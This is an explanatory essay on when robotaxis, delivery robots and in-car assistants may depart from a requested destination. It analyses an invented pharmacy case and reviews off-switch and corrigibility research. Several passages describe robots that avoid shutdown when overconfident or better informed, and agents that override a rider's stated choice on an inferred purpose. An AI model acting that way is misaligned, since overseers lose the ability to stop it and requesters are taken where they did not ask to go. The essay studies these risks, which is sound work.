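# When navigation and delivery agents should deviate from a requested destination

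## What does naming a destination settle, and what counts as deviating from it?

Navigation and delivery agents are systems that take a destination from a person and work out how to reach it. Some only advise, like an app that suggests turns to a driver. Others make the trip themselves, like a robotaxi carrying a passenger or a drone or robot delivering a parcel. Most trips end where the person asked, but sometimes the system takes another road, stops early, heads for a different address or declines to go. It may have a good reason, such as a flooded street, or a bad one, such as a payment from a shop along the way.

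Whether an agent should depart from a request depends first on what the person asked for, and a destination typed into an app leaves much unspecified. The person who orders the trip or delivery is the *requester*, and the place they name or mark on the map is the *stated destination*. A *deviation* is a departure from the stated destination, or from the route the requester chose or saw on the screen, without a new instruction from the requester. If a rider enters a new address halfway through a trip, driving there is not a deviation, however much the route changes.

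### What a request can fix

A request can settle up to four things: the place, the exact spot where the vehicle stops (the *drop-off point*), the route, and the *purpose*, meaning what the requester wants to achieve by going there. A rider who asks for a city hospital by name settles only the place. The route is still open, and so is the drop-off point, because a large hospital has several entrances. The purpose is also unclear from the request, since the rider may be starting a night shift or bringing in a child with a fever.

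Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes enough about its service to show who decides each part of a trip. Its software plans the route, and riders can see the way to the pickup and to the destination on a map, according to Waymo's help pages. Riders have more say over the drop-off point. Waymo says they can pick a suggested spot or set one by hand, and can change it after requesting the car. They can also request up to four stops on a trip, in order. Skipping one would be a deviation even if the car reached the last address on time.

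Rules for taxis with human drivers give passengers more control over the route. The ones cited here set a default that the passenger can override. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Yellow Taxi Passenger Bill of Rights* entitles riders to the most direct route or one of their choice, and the city's law on the subject uses the blunter phrase "direct the route taken". Under *Shortest convenient route to be taken*, an ordinance of the City of Topeka, Kansas, a driver who takes any other route breaks the law unless the passenger directed it. In England, Lichfield District Council's *Your rights as a passenger* likewise requires drivers to take the shortest route possible and to follow instructions about the route. A Waymo rider can change the route by adding a stop or moving the drop-off point, but that gives the rider less control than telling a driver which bridge to take.

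### Driving and choosing where to go

Engineers and regulators separate driving a vehicle from deciding where it goes. The usual version of this distinction goes back to J. A. Michon's 1985 work on driver behaviour. SAE International (2021) builds on it in J3016, the standard that defines automation levels 0 to 5. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to go, and by which roads. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. Operational effort is the split-second correction of steering and brakes. SAE International groups tactical and operational effort as the "dynamic driving task" and excludes strategic effort.

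California has written this into law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues testing and deployment permits for driverless vehicles, announced new rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the dynamic driving task to exclude strategic functions "such as trip scheduling, selection of destinations and waypoints" (a waypoint is a point the vehicle must pass through on the way). A passenger "may summon a vehicle or input a destination" but does not drive, monitor or operate the vehicle. FAME's *Dynamic driving task* (2025), an entry in a shared European vocabulary for automated driving, makes the same exclusion.

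A rider who names a destination therefore does not become the driver, and a car can perform the entire driving task without fault yet take its passenger to the wrong place. In the safety case it files with the California DMV, a manufacturer must argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Arriving at the wrong address is not such a risk unless the address is itself dangerous.

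Tactical and strategic decisions are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. If a car cannot get into a crowded turn lane, for example, that tactical failure changes its route, which is a strategic matter that the requester supposedly controls.

SAE International describes strategic decisions, such as where to go, as "user-determined", even where navigation software makes part of them. In a private car, the user is probably the person inside. For ride-hailing and delivery fleets, however, SAE International says the user is the dispatcher or dispatching company, and that route planning "and even destination selection" may run automatically to serve purposes that user defines. It also lists trip route selection, along with payment, among the functions of running a fleet. The standard therefore treats choosing a destination as a separate job from driving, but it leaves much of that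 job to the company in a fleet and does not establish that the rider's word governs the trip.

### Who has a say, and who can put things right

Five parties besides the requester may have a claim on where the vehicle goes. The *passenger* rides in the vehicle, the *recipient* waits for a delivery, and the *operator* is the company that runs the vehicle, robot or navigation service. A *remote assistant* is a person elsewhere who advises a driverless vehicle and can give it revised goals without steering it. The public authority is usually the police or another emergency service, which in California can tell a fleet to leave or avoid an area.

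In a robotaxi, the requester and the passenger are usually the same person, partly because the operator requires it. Waymo's terms of service (2023) require account holders to be present for the whole of any ride they request. However, Waymo also lets teenagers aged 14 to 17 in the Phoenix area ride on accounts linked to a parent's or guardian's, and a parent who is not in the car may have views about where it should stop. Delivery routinely separates the two roles. SAE International sorts human users into drivers, passengers, people ready to take over the driving, dispatchers and remote assistants. These categories don't cover someone who orders a parcel from home or the neighbour it is meant for.

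A voice assistant in the cabin does not yet add a seventh party. Waymo (2026) offers Google's Gemini in its cars as a beta feature that stays inactive until the rider engages it. According to the company's statement in Just Auto, Gemini can pass on a request to pull over but does not otherwise control the car's movement or route. A change of plan that a rider mentions to Gemini may therefore not reach the system that plans the route.

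The harm a wrong deviation can do depends on what is travelling, and is usually smallest when an app is advising a driver. In an example Google publishes for its in-car assistant, a driver asks whether to avoid traffic from an event, and Gemini recommends another route to save 10 minutes. If the advice is poor, the driver loses a few minutes and can ignore it at the next junction. That safeguard is weaker for a driver who does not know the area and cannot check the advice.

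When a vehicle carries a passenger, the mistake leaves them in the wrong place, perhaps late at night or too far from their destination to walk. They have limited ways to correct it. They can edit the trip, call the operator's support staff, or tap "Pull over". Waymo's *In-car features* explains that the car then looks for a safe place to stop. Pulling over ends the ride without returning the car to the road the passenger wanted, and the safe place may be far from anything useful.

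A delivery robot or drone has no one inside to notice that something is wrong. The requester and the recipient find out from a tracking screen or an empty doorstep, and correcting the problem falls almost entirely to the operator. A late book often hardly matters, and the sender can post another if needed, but late insulin can harm the recipient. SAE International gives the example of a delivery vehicle on a closed campus that suffers a failure, parks at the roadside and returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. This is a sound outcome for the vehicle, but SAE International does not mention the parcel.

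### Four forms of deviation

**Changing the route** does not change the stated destination, and riders routinely accept it. Waymo warns them that the route may change or become a little longer during the trip, for instance when the car avoids a busy intersection, misses a turn or cannot join a shared turn lane because of traffic. It adds that the best route for its cars may differ from a human driver's. The fare does not change, because Waymo bases it on the most direct route. Duffy's *We spent two days riding Waymo's driverless taxis* describes ten rides near Phoenix in 2021 on which the vans often took calm neighbourhood streets instead of faster roads. Where the software disfavoured a left turn, it routed the van straight through the junction and then through three right turns.

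Comparing a trip with the line on the screen will not catch every bad route. If the blue line already goes the long way round, a car that follows it exactly has not deviated from anything. Judging such a trip takes a second yardstick, the *reference route*, which is the best route available on the information at hand at the time. The California DMV has something close to this for heavy driverless trucks. It defines a "direct route" as the most efficient path between two designated sites, such as a distribution centre and a terminal, without detours or stops except those that safety, servicing or regulation requires. If the normal road closes, such a truck may use an alternate route only where it has to keep moving for safety, and not for a commercial reason. (A "detour" in the DMV's vocabulary is an official diversion around a closed street, which is narrower than the everyday word.)

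**Stopping short** means ending the trip before the stated destination. Mild cases are so common that they hardly register as deviations. According to Waymo, a car may be unable to reach the exact spot because of closures, traffic, construction, pedestrians, parked cars, or parking rules at places like bus stops and red curbs. If the rider has to walk, the app shows the walking time and gives directions. Duffy found this one-sided, remarking that a human driver might stop in a fire lane but Waymo would not: "It's really just take. Waymo does not give." When SFO (2026) admitted Waymo's passenger service in January, the cars stopped at the airport's Rental Car Center, where travellers take the AirTrain to the terminals.

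Stopping short of the destination can be much less welcome when the rider has no warning. Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026) reports that Sam Schwartz's car stopped in San Francisco about three-tenths of a mile from his hotel. Waymo attributed the stop to a restriction it had placed after learning of a planned protest. Schwartz and his wife, who is disabled and has trouble walking long distances, walked the rest, and the company refunded the fare. The distance was not long for a city drop-off, but Schwartz learned about the restriction only after the car had stopped, whereas a traveller can learn about the Rental Car Center before booking and choose a different way to the airport. Some stops allow no warning at all, and Waymo tells riders that the car will pull over, or stop in the road if necessary, when its software determines that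 to be safest.

**Substituting another destination** means taking the passenger or goods somewhere the requester did not name. Couriers do this every day when they leave parcels with neighbours, and people are usually satisfied with the result. Johns (2025), in *Waymo detour leaves SF tourist temporarily stuck inside garage with other robotaxis*, reported a case involving a passenger. Darren Findling, a visitor, asked to go to a convention at San Francisco's Moscone Center and arrived in a garage full of parked Waymos. SAE International defines a trip as travel along a whole pathway from the point of origin to "a destination", so Findling's ride to the garage would count as a trip. Waymo's 2023 terms, however, list failure to reach the "designated destination" alongside flat tires and accidents as a problem the rider has to report.

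**Refusing the trip** means that the vehicle never sets out for the stated destination. Usually the address is outside the service area or the ride is too long. Under its 2023 terms, Waymo may change where the service runs and set a minimum or maximum distance for any single ride. The company also rules out certain errands, such as a visit to a drive-through. Refusals can cover a whole region at once, as they did after the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the app was notifying some customers that Bay Area service had paused. Refusal does requesters the least harm of the four in most cases, because they stay where they were and are free to find another ride, but the harm is no longer small if they need to leave the place they are in.

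### The pharmacy at 21:40

One invented case raises all four possibilities. At 21:40 a rider asks to go to a pharmacy across town that closed at 21:30. The usual road there is flooding, and a rival pharmacy along the way pays the operator for visits.

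## Should the agent follow the words or the purpose behind them?

The rider in the pharmacy case has named a real place, and the car can take them there. It can also act on the rider's purpose, which is probably to buy medicine, and drive to a pharmacy that is open. For now, we can ignore the flooded road and the rival's payment, and assume that a third pharmacy, which pays nobody, is open until midnight.

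If the car goes where the rider said, the rider can predict where it will stop. They may have told a friend to wait outside the shop, or planned to catch a bus from the stop opposite, and either plan fails if the car reinterprets the address on the way. Errors are also easier to trace, because the first thing to check is the address. If the car was guessing at the rider's purpose, the cause could equally be the shop's listed hours or an assumption in the software about why people visit pharmacies at night.

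Guessing a purpose also requires information about the person, which can be as private as a pregnancy, an addiction or a child's illness when the trip is to a pharmacy. A car that follows the words needs only the address. Tesla's cars already use more than that to predict destinations, including the driver's usual routes, the time of day and calendar entries, according to the company's *Maps and Navigation*. A wrong prediction on a screen does little harm because the driver can type over it, but it would matter more if the car acted on it.

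The rider also has a right to make choices without explaining them. They may be the pharmacist coming back for forgotten keys, or they may be meeting someone in the car park. Taxi rules that let the passenger direct the route rest on a similar idea.

One argument for following the purpose is that people often enter a destination they don't mean. A rider might misspell a street, or pick the first of two identical street names and get the one in a suburb 30 kilometres away. Correcting this is hardly a deviation, because the rider never meant to go there. A rider who asks for a closed shop does mean the place they named, but may not know it is closed. Similarly, a traveller who asks for Terminal 2 because their airline used to leave from there will miss their flight if the car follows the request literally.

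*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) traces software that acts on what people probably meant to Warren Teitelman's 1970 "Do What I Mean" work, which corrected programmers' errors by interpreting the intent behind what they wrote. The paper also gives a commercial argument for following the words, since a coffee robot that ignores coffee orders is unlikely to sell well.

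An agent has better reason to correct a rider's factual mistake than to override the rider's preferences. The car may well have the pharmacy's opening hours when the rider doesn't. But if it chooses the third pharmacy because it is cheaper or has better parking, it replaces the rider's judgment of what matters with its own. Even the opening hours can mislead the agent, because the rider may know the pharmacy is closed and want to go there anyway.

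### Obey, act or ask

The agent can also ask the rider, and a small calculation shows when it is best to obey, act on a guess about the purpose, or ask. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's guess is right. Compared with obeying, acting on the guess gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. Let *c* be the loss from asking. Suppose for now that the rider always answers correctly, so an agent that asks loses only *c* even if its guess was wrong.

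| Choice | If the guess is right | If the guess is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on the guess | *G* | −*L* | *pG* − (1−*p*)*L* |
| Ask first | *G* − *c* | −*c* | *pG* − *c* |

Acting is better than obeying when *pG* is greater than (1−*p*)*L*, or equivalently when the odds *p*/(1−*p*) exceed *L*/*G*. Asking is better than acting when *c* is below (1−*p*)*L*, the expected loss that the question removes, and better than obeying when *c* is below *pG*.

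In the pharmacy example, suppose the agent is 85% sure the rider wants any open pharmacy. Going straight to one saves 20 minutes compared with driving to the closed shop first. If the guess is wrong, the rider loses 40 minutes getting back to where they wanted to be. Answering a question takes the rider half a minute.

- Obeying is worth 0 minutes, by definition.
- Acting is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 40 = 17 − 6 = 11 minutes.
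- Asking is worth 17 − 0.5 = 16.5 minutes.

The odds here are 5.7 to 1 and *L*/*G* is 2, so acting on the guess is comfortably better than obeying, as it would be for any *p* above two-thirds. But asking is better than either, and would still be better than acting if the question took the rider nearly six minutes. Asking is usually best when a person is awake and looking at a screen, because answering a question is much less trouble than a wrong trip.

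The result depends heavily on what *L* includes. The 40 minutes counts only lost time. A rider who is alone at night, or who cannot walk far, loses more from being dropped off in the wrong place, and many people would resent being overruled even if they lost no time. If these harms add the equivalent of 80 minutes to *L*, the value of acting falls to 17 − 18 = −1, which is worse than driving to the closed shop, while the value of asking stays the same.

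The timing of the warning also matters. At booking, a notice that the shop closed at 21:30 is almost no trouble, and nobody has set off yet. Ten minutes into the ride, the car may have passed the turn for the open pharmacy, so *G* has shrunk and the rider has to decide in a hurry. A phone app advising a human driver can hardly get this wrong, since it can display the warning and let the driver decide.

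Asking is more disruptive if the rider is asleep. Suppose waking them is as bad as losing eight minutes. Asking is then worth 9 and acting is worth 11, so acting looks better. However, a sleeping rider can't notice an unexpected turn and object, so a car that guesses wrong will go all the way to the wrong place. With *L* at 120 minutes, acting is worth −1 again, and the car should wake the rider. The car therefore shouldn't act without asking just because the rider is asleep, unless the loss is small.

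A rider who is awake but wearing headphones may miss the question. If there is an even chance of an answer, asking is worth 13.5 minutes when the agent acts on its guess if the rider doesn't reply, but only 8 when it goes to the stated destination instead. Never asking is worth 11. On these figures, silence should count as a yes, assuming the agent's 85% is right.

A delivery agent has no passenger to ask, so it has to message the requester, and sometimes the recipient. A reply may take 20 minutes, but waiting often does little harm. A robot carrying a book loses only working time, though a hot meal gets worse as it waits. The two people may also give different answers. A sender may want the parcel left at the shop tonight, while the recipient knows that nobody will be there to take it in. Following the instruction by default is also riskier than it is with a passenger, because a parcel left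 outside a locked shop may be gone by morning. Until someone replies, it is often best to return the parcel to the depot.

### Why a robot would defer, and when it would not

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied almost the same choice for a different reason. They wanted to know whether a machine built to pursue a goal would let a person switch it off, given that being off usually prevents it from reaching the goal. In their game, a robot moves first and can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot is designed to maximise the human's benefit, which may be positive or negative, but it has only a probability estimate of that benefit.

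Waiting in this game corresponds to asking in the pharmacy case. The main theorem is that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate leaves some chance that the action helps and some chance that it hurts. A rational human stops only the harmful actions, so a robot built to help them loses nothing by being stopped and gains by avoiding mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value to someone who uses it well. With the pharmacy figures, their formula makes waiting worth 6 minutes more than acting, the same (1−*p*)*L* as above, before subtracting anything for the question itself.

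The incentive has two sources: the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants, and the person's ability to choose well. Remove either and it can disappear. For people who make mistakes, and a robot whose estimate follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the value of waiting over the best alternative as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate of the benefit. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision tracks the real benefit, and Pr(C) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person does not use the off switch at random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they did. A confident robot therefore has reason not to wait for a person whose decisions are erratic.

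Their example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible, they write, to show the toddler "a big red off switch". An adult rider can be unreliable as well, if they are drunk or half asleep or have misread the screen. Suppose that the pharmacy rider gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Asking then beats acting by

(1−*p*)*L* − *e*[*pG* + (1−*p*)*L*] − *c*

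which comes to 5.5 − 23*e* minutes. The advantage is gone once the rider answers wrongly about 24% of the time. Most awake adults will do better than that with a plain question like "This pharmacy closed at 21:30. Go there anyway?", and worse with one that takes three sentences to read.

Certainty does more damage, because a robot that puts *p* at 1 gains nothing from asking, however sensible the person is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a version where the robot learns from the person's messages. If the person is prone to error, the robot will leave the off switch working only if it has some uncertainty. The paper therefore recommends avoiding machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

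Designers can't just make the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from. A car that doubted every address would ask riders to confirm trips to the supermarket, the dentist and their own homes. Riders would soon tap "yes" without reading, which would raise *e* and make the useful questions worthless.

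They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game, a limit that matters a good deal in a car. If the robot has other sources, it may have reason to avoid the off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A car that can read the rider's calendar, past trips and messages is in this position, because the more it can learn without the rider's knowledge, the less it needs to ask.

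### When the robot's picture of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues removed the robot's option to ask and studied repeated orders. At each step, a human orders an action and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Both benefit from the same outcomes. The human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot has to infer those weights from the orders. In a car, the features might be travel time, price and walking distance. To keep the mathematics manageable, each situation is independent of the last, so a trip reveals something about the rider's tastes but does not affect the circumstances of the next trip.

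Milli and colleagues measure a robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, how much better the person does with it than with a robot that always obeys. They prove that a robot which acts on its average estimate of the weights, given the orders so far, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. So if people ever give orders that don't serve them, a robot that always obeys leaves them worse off. The autonomy advantage comes with more disobedience as the robot learns, and in the long run the robot follows an order only when the order was the best choice anyway.

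People who make more mistakes stand to gain more from a robot that learns what they want from their orders, but the benefit takes longer to arrive because their orders are less reliable evidence. This is a problem for a taxi service, where a visitor may take only two rides and leave before the robot has learned enough to help.

All of this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models, using ten possible actions and ten relevant features. When the model included extra features that the person did not care about, the robot was more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out features that the person did care about, the robot was less obedient, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed.

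Suppose the car's model in the pharmacy example has features for travel time and the chance of buying medicine, but none for working at the shop or meeting someone there. The model then never counts a longer trip or a closed counter in a destination's favor, so no set of weights can make the closed pharmacy the best choice. The car would disobey the order no matter how often the rider repeated it.

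A milder version of the same error is probably more common. Suppose the missing reasons make the car 99% confident that the passenger wants a different pharmacy, when only 60% of people who ask for a closed pharmacy at that hour want a different one.

- By the car's own figures, acting is worth 19.4 minutes and a question would prevent only 0.4 minutes of expected loss. That is less than the half-minute it costs, so the car doesn't ask.
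- In fact, acting is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4 minutes, and asking would have been worth 11.5.

Because of the gap in the model, the agent picks the wrong destination and also doesn't ask the question that would have exposed the error. This is a good reason to distrust the earlier result about silence. With the true figure of 60% and an even chance of an answer, asking and treating silence as a yes is worth 3.5 minutes, while asking and falling back on the stated destination is worth 5.5. An operator that isn't sure of its estimates should keep the stated destination when nobody answers, and accept losing a few minutes when the guess was good.

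Milli and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to change how the robot learns. A robot can start with assumptions about what people generally want, or it can look for the preferences that best explain this person's orders. They show that a robot using the second method, maximum likelihood, is at least as obedient to a person's first order as any other robot of this kind. Its behavior also stays the same if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. A car using this method would give the benefit of the doubt to the new rider who really does want the closed pharmacy, while a car relying on what most riders want might overrule them on the first evening.

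The other remedy is a trial period. The simulated robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking how often its model would have led it to follow them anyway. A robot with a well-specified model should nearly always follow a first order. If this robot would often have done something else, its model was probably missing a feature, so it kept obeying. The check recovered much of what the faulty model would have lost, and had no long-run downside when the model was sound. An operator could run the same test on past trips by counting how often its software would have overruled riders who turned out to want exactly the destination they had typed.

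The results are theorems and simulations about abstract features, not trials with passengers. The direction of the error still carries over to navigation and delivery agents, because software with too short a list of human motives disobeys too much rather than too little.

### Later replies

The first reply challenged the assumption that the robot has the right kind of model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built scenarios in which a mistake in the programmed reward function leaves the robot with no incentive to obey a shutdown order. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.) Carey prefers a system whose obedience depends on one small, verified component to one that obeys only if its entire model of human preferences is correct. A robotaxi should likewise have a "Pull over" button that stops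 the car regardless of what the route planner has inferred about the rider.

*Human Control* (2023) sets out four conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this kind will comply with shutdown. Two of them look hard to meet on the road. The person must never ask for an unnecessary stop, and the agent must have access to everything the person has observed. Riders often ask for stops they don't need, and a rider may spot a friend on the pavement whom the car wouldn't recognise.

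Differences in information complicate deference even when the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a robot and a human who each see only part of the situation. Their best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, because it may have seen something that the human would want to act on but has no way of learning. More communication never lowers the best result the pair can achieve, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often, because a small message sometimes allows a strategy in which the robot defers selectively. A car that can show the rider only one short line has this kind of limited communication, so adding a prompt to the screen won't necessarily make the system more deferential overall.

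Other work builds in deference directly instead of trying to derive it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's objectives so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones tie, with deference to the human at the top and the ordinary task at the bottom. On the top objective, the agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting outright or switching itself off, so no amount of time saved can make up for acting outright. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an agent needs both a representation of its own uncertainty and a ranked set of objectives of this sort.

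A strict ranking protects the rider from an overconfident model, since the car that was 99% sure would have had to ask. But it also makes the car wake a sleeping rider to approve a change that saves thirty seconds. A ranking suits changes of destination better than changes of route, because destinations change rarely and getting one wrong has serious consequences. A car may adjust its route several times per trip, and most riders would rather not hear about it.

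### How well can software infer what people want?

The calculation needs a value for *p*, and the evidence for one is much better for routes than for destinations. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their choices. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied it to taxi routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), using GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model makes a route exponentially less likely the worse it is for the driver, so an occasional poor choice of road doesn't upset the whole estimate. Milli and colleagues note that this is the maximum-likelihood method under a particular assumption about how noisy people's choices are, and suggest that it may work well in practice because it tolerates errors in that assumption.

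Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the approach to road networks around the world. It reported a 16–24% relative improvement in how often the suggested route matched the one people drove. That is a large gain for a mature product, and it came from suggesting the routes drivers take even when another would be faster. But drivers' routes can be observed afterwards, and there are millions of examples, all with the destination already fixed. Such data doesn't show why someone chose a destination, such as a pharmacy.

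In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) address that harder problem. They used questionnaires and interviews to collect 1,120 usable accounts of realistic trips from 226 adults, then had GPT-4o produce an altered copy of each. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to process each account in two stages. It first infers the passenger's purpose and destination, urgency, physical or emotional condition, travel preference and risk tolerance. From these it produces an objective for the trip, such as "hospital", and a driving style (aggressive, standard or conservative).

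On 240 real cases held back from training, the model got the trip objective right 81.25% of the time, up from 37.5% before training. It got the driving style right 85.42% of the time. At 81.25% accuracy, acting on the guess in the pharmacy example is worth 8.75 minutes, but asking is still better at 15.75 minutes.

That would be a respectable *p*, but a car probably couldn't achieve it. Luo and colleagues added the model's inputs one group at a time and measured the average accuracy over the two objectives. With only what the passenger said, accuracy was 51.25%. Adding personal attributes, emotional and physical state, observable behaviour and any emergency raised it to 58.96%. Adding the scenario raised it to 83.34%. The scenario is a written summary of the situation, which no car receives, and in several of the published examples it more or less gives the answer. One describes a mother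 with a baby who "urgently needs to reach the hospital", and another describes a housekeeper seeking a restful trip home. The correct objectives are "hospital" and "home".

A real robotaxi also has the address the rider typed, which spoken remarks often leave out, so 51.25% probably understates how well it could do. The apparent usefulness of each group of inputs can also depend on the order in which the groups are added. Still, a *p* of 59% is below the two-thirds needed for acting to be better than obeying in the pharmacy case. The result also matters for privacy, because the personal groups of inputs include age, occupation, health problems, facial expression, posture and gaze, and adding all of them to the passenger's words, along with any emergency, raised the figure by less than eight percentage points.

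Average accuracy also doesn't give the chance that a model is right about a particular trip. If a model is right in 81% of cases, its answer may be almost certain for a commute but little more than a guess for a trip to a pharmacy, and an agent has to tell these cases apart to decide when to ask. Luo and colleagues' model always outputs an objective and cannot ask. They call it a research prototype that they had not tested with passengers in a vehicle, and say that uncertainty estimation, fail-safe limits and human oversight should come before any deployment. GPT-4o produced the labels for passengers' inner states by interpreting what people reported about themselves, and it also judged whether the model's open-ended answers, such as the trip objective, matched the labels.

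In one of their cases, it is hard to say whether the model infers a request or is told it. A woman with severe motion sickness says she wishes the car would slow down a little or make a stop, and the model changes the trip objective to a safe roadside location. She has half asked for that, and most human drivers would pull over. But they would probably ask "Shall I stop?" first, which takes two seconds and lets her say if she would rather get home.

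### What assistants in cars may do to a destination

The language models now going into cars come with general rules from their developers on interpreting requests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to the person's underlying goals, and respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to consider the intent behind the wording and to weigh the risk of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Both leave the weighing to the model's judgement. In the pharmacy case, an overly literal reading means driving to the closed shop without telling the passenger, while an overly liberal one might mean going to a supermarket that sells the same painkillers. Neither document was written for vehicles, and an operator that wanted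 consistent behaviour would have to supply its own values for *L* and *c*.

Waymo has responded by keeping its assistant, Gemini, from controlling the route, though Gemini can pass on requests to pull over. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) announced in August that the feature was live in those cars. Before the launch, Jane Manchun Wong found an earlier version of Gemini's instructions, more than 1,200 lines long, in the code of Waymo's app and described it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant*. The instructions show how the designers thought about ambiguity.

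If a rider mumbles, the assistant is to "Guess and Confirm", offering its best guess as a yes-or-no question instead of asking the rider to repeat themselves. For vague complaints about comfort it should, in order of preference, clarify if the remark could mean several things, act on its best guess if one meaning stands out, and direct the rider to the right control if it can't make the change itself. This is close to the obey, act or ask calculation without the numbers, and it is sensible for air conditioning, where *L* is a minute of being too cold. In the examples, though, the assistant asks more readily than the rule suggests. When a rider says it is a little chilly, for example, the assistant asks what temperature they would like.

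The assistant has no tool for changing the route. If a rider says "drop me off here", it replies that it can't stop the car, but that they can edit the drop-off in the app or press the pull-over button. The script handles "Can I get out now?" less well. If a rider asks this in a moving car, the assistant is to answer that they can leave when the car stops at the destination, which treats the remark as a question about the doors. Someone who feels ill or frightened might say the same words and mean that they want to get out. Unlike the other replies on stopping that Wong quotes, this one doesn't mention the button. The version Waymo launched can take a spoken request to pull over, which solves part of the problem.

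Keeping the assistant separate from the driving prevents a misheard word from sending anyone to the wrong suburb. But riders have to change the destination themselves on a screen, even if they have just told the assistant the new one.

Tesla has gone further in the cars it sells to private owners. Gizmodo's *Tesla's Holiday Update Lets You Put Grok in Charge of Mapping Out Directions* (2025) reports that drivers can add and edit destinations by talking to Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company. In Tesla's demonstration, a man asks for a tour of San Francisco with stops at landmarks like the Ferry Building and Pier 39. According to Tesla North's *Tesla's New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025), Grok can also remove or reorder stops mid-trip, and the car then drives there if Tesla's supervised self-driving software is on. So if Grok misunderstands a request, the car can go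 the wrong way without anyone touching the screen. The safeguard is a licensed driver who is supposed to watch the road and can take over, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

Tesla's driverless service is closer to Waymo's. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, riders change their destination in the mobile app and request a pull-over on the car's touchscreen. Wilson (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi*, reported in October that both vehicles now also had Grok @bot, an assistant for automating tasks during the ride.

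The separation may not last. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (July 2026) that Tesla was working on voice control of the self-driving system itself. A Tesla owner had complained that he couldn't tell the car which driveway to use, and wanted to be able to say "that house" and have the car remember it. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied that the company was working on it. A human driver can see which house the passenger is pointing at, but the car would have to guess among several, so the system will need some way to check which one the passenger means before it turns in.

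*Autoware.Flex* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2024) handles spoken instructions more cautiously. A language model translates what the person says into a fixed format, and the vehicle carries it out only if it matches a rule that the designers have tested in simulation and the rule's conditions hold. One condition forbids lane changes above 70 kilometres an hour. The system checks the conditions for ten seconds and drops the instruction if they never hold. It ignores anything that matches no rule. The design covers only manoeuvres, but it could easily be extended to destinations by requiring a spoken change of address to match a place on the map and be confirmed with a tap. Ignoring unmatched instructions would need rethinking, though, because a rider who says "not that pharmacy, the one by the station" and gets no reply can't tell whether the car is changing course, has misheard, or has dropped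 the request.

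## When may an agent refuse or change a destination to prevent harm?

An agent may have reason to refuse a request it understands perfectly, because it can detect a danger that the requester can't. The standard example is a guide dog whose handler thinks it is dawdling at a crossing and says "hop up", the usual command to move on. A trained dog ignores the command if a car is coming. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that could do the same job and described what it would have to determine before refusing. They call the behaviour *intelligent disobedience*, which here means refusing or altering an instruction to prevent harm while still serving the person's aim.

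A guide dog that waits at the kerb is still helping its handler, who wants to reach the other side alive. A dog that took its handler home because roads are dangerous would prevent just as much harm, but it would not help the handler get across.

### Five steps on a flooded road

Suppose the pharmacy in the earlier example is open and nobody pays for visits, so the flooded road is the only problem. Mirsky and Stone divide the decision into five steps.

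1. *Global objectives* are standing aims that apply on every trip, such as keeping the rider safe.
2. *Local objectives* are what the person wants now. The rider wants to be at the pharmacy.
3. *Plan recognition* means working out how the person expects to get there. The rider has seen the usual road on the app's map and probably assumes the car will take it.
4. The *consistency check* compares that plan with the standing aims. Driving into deep water conflicts with keeping the rider safe.
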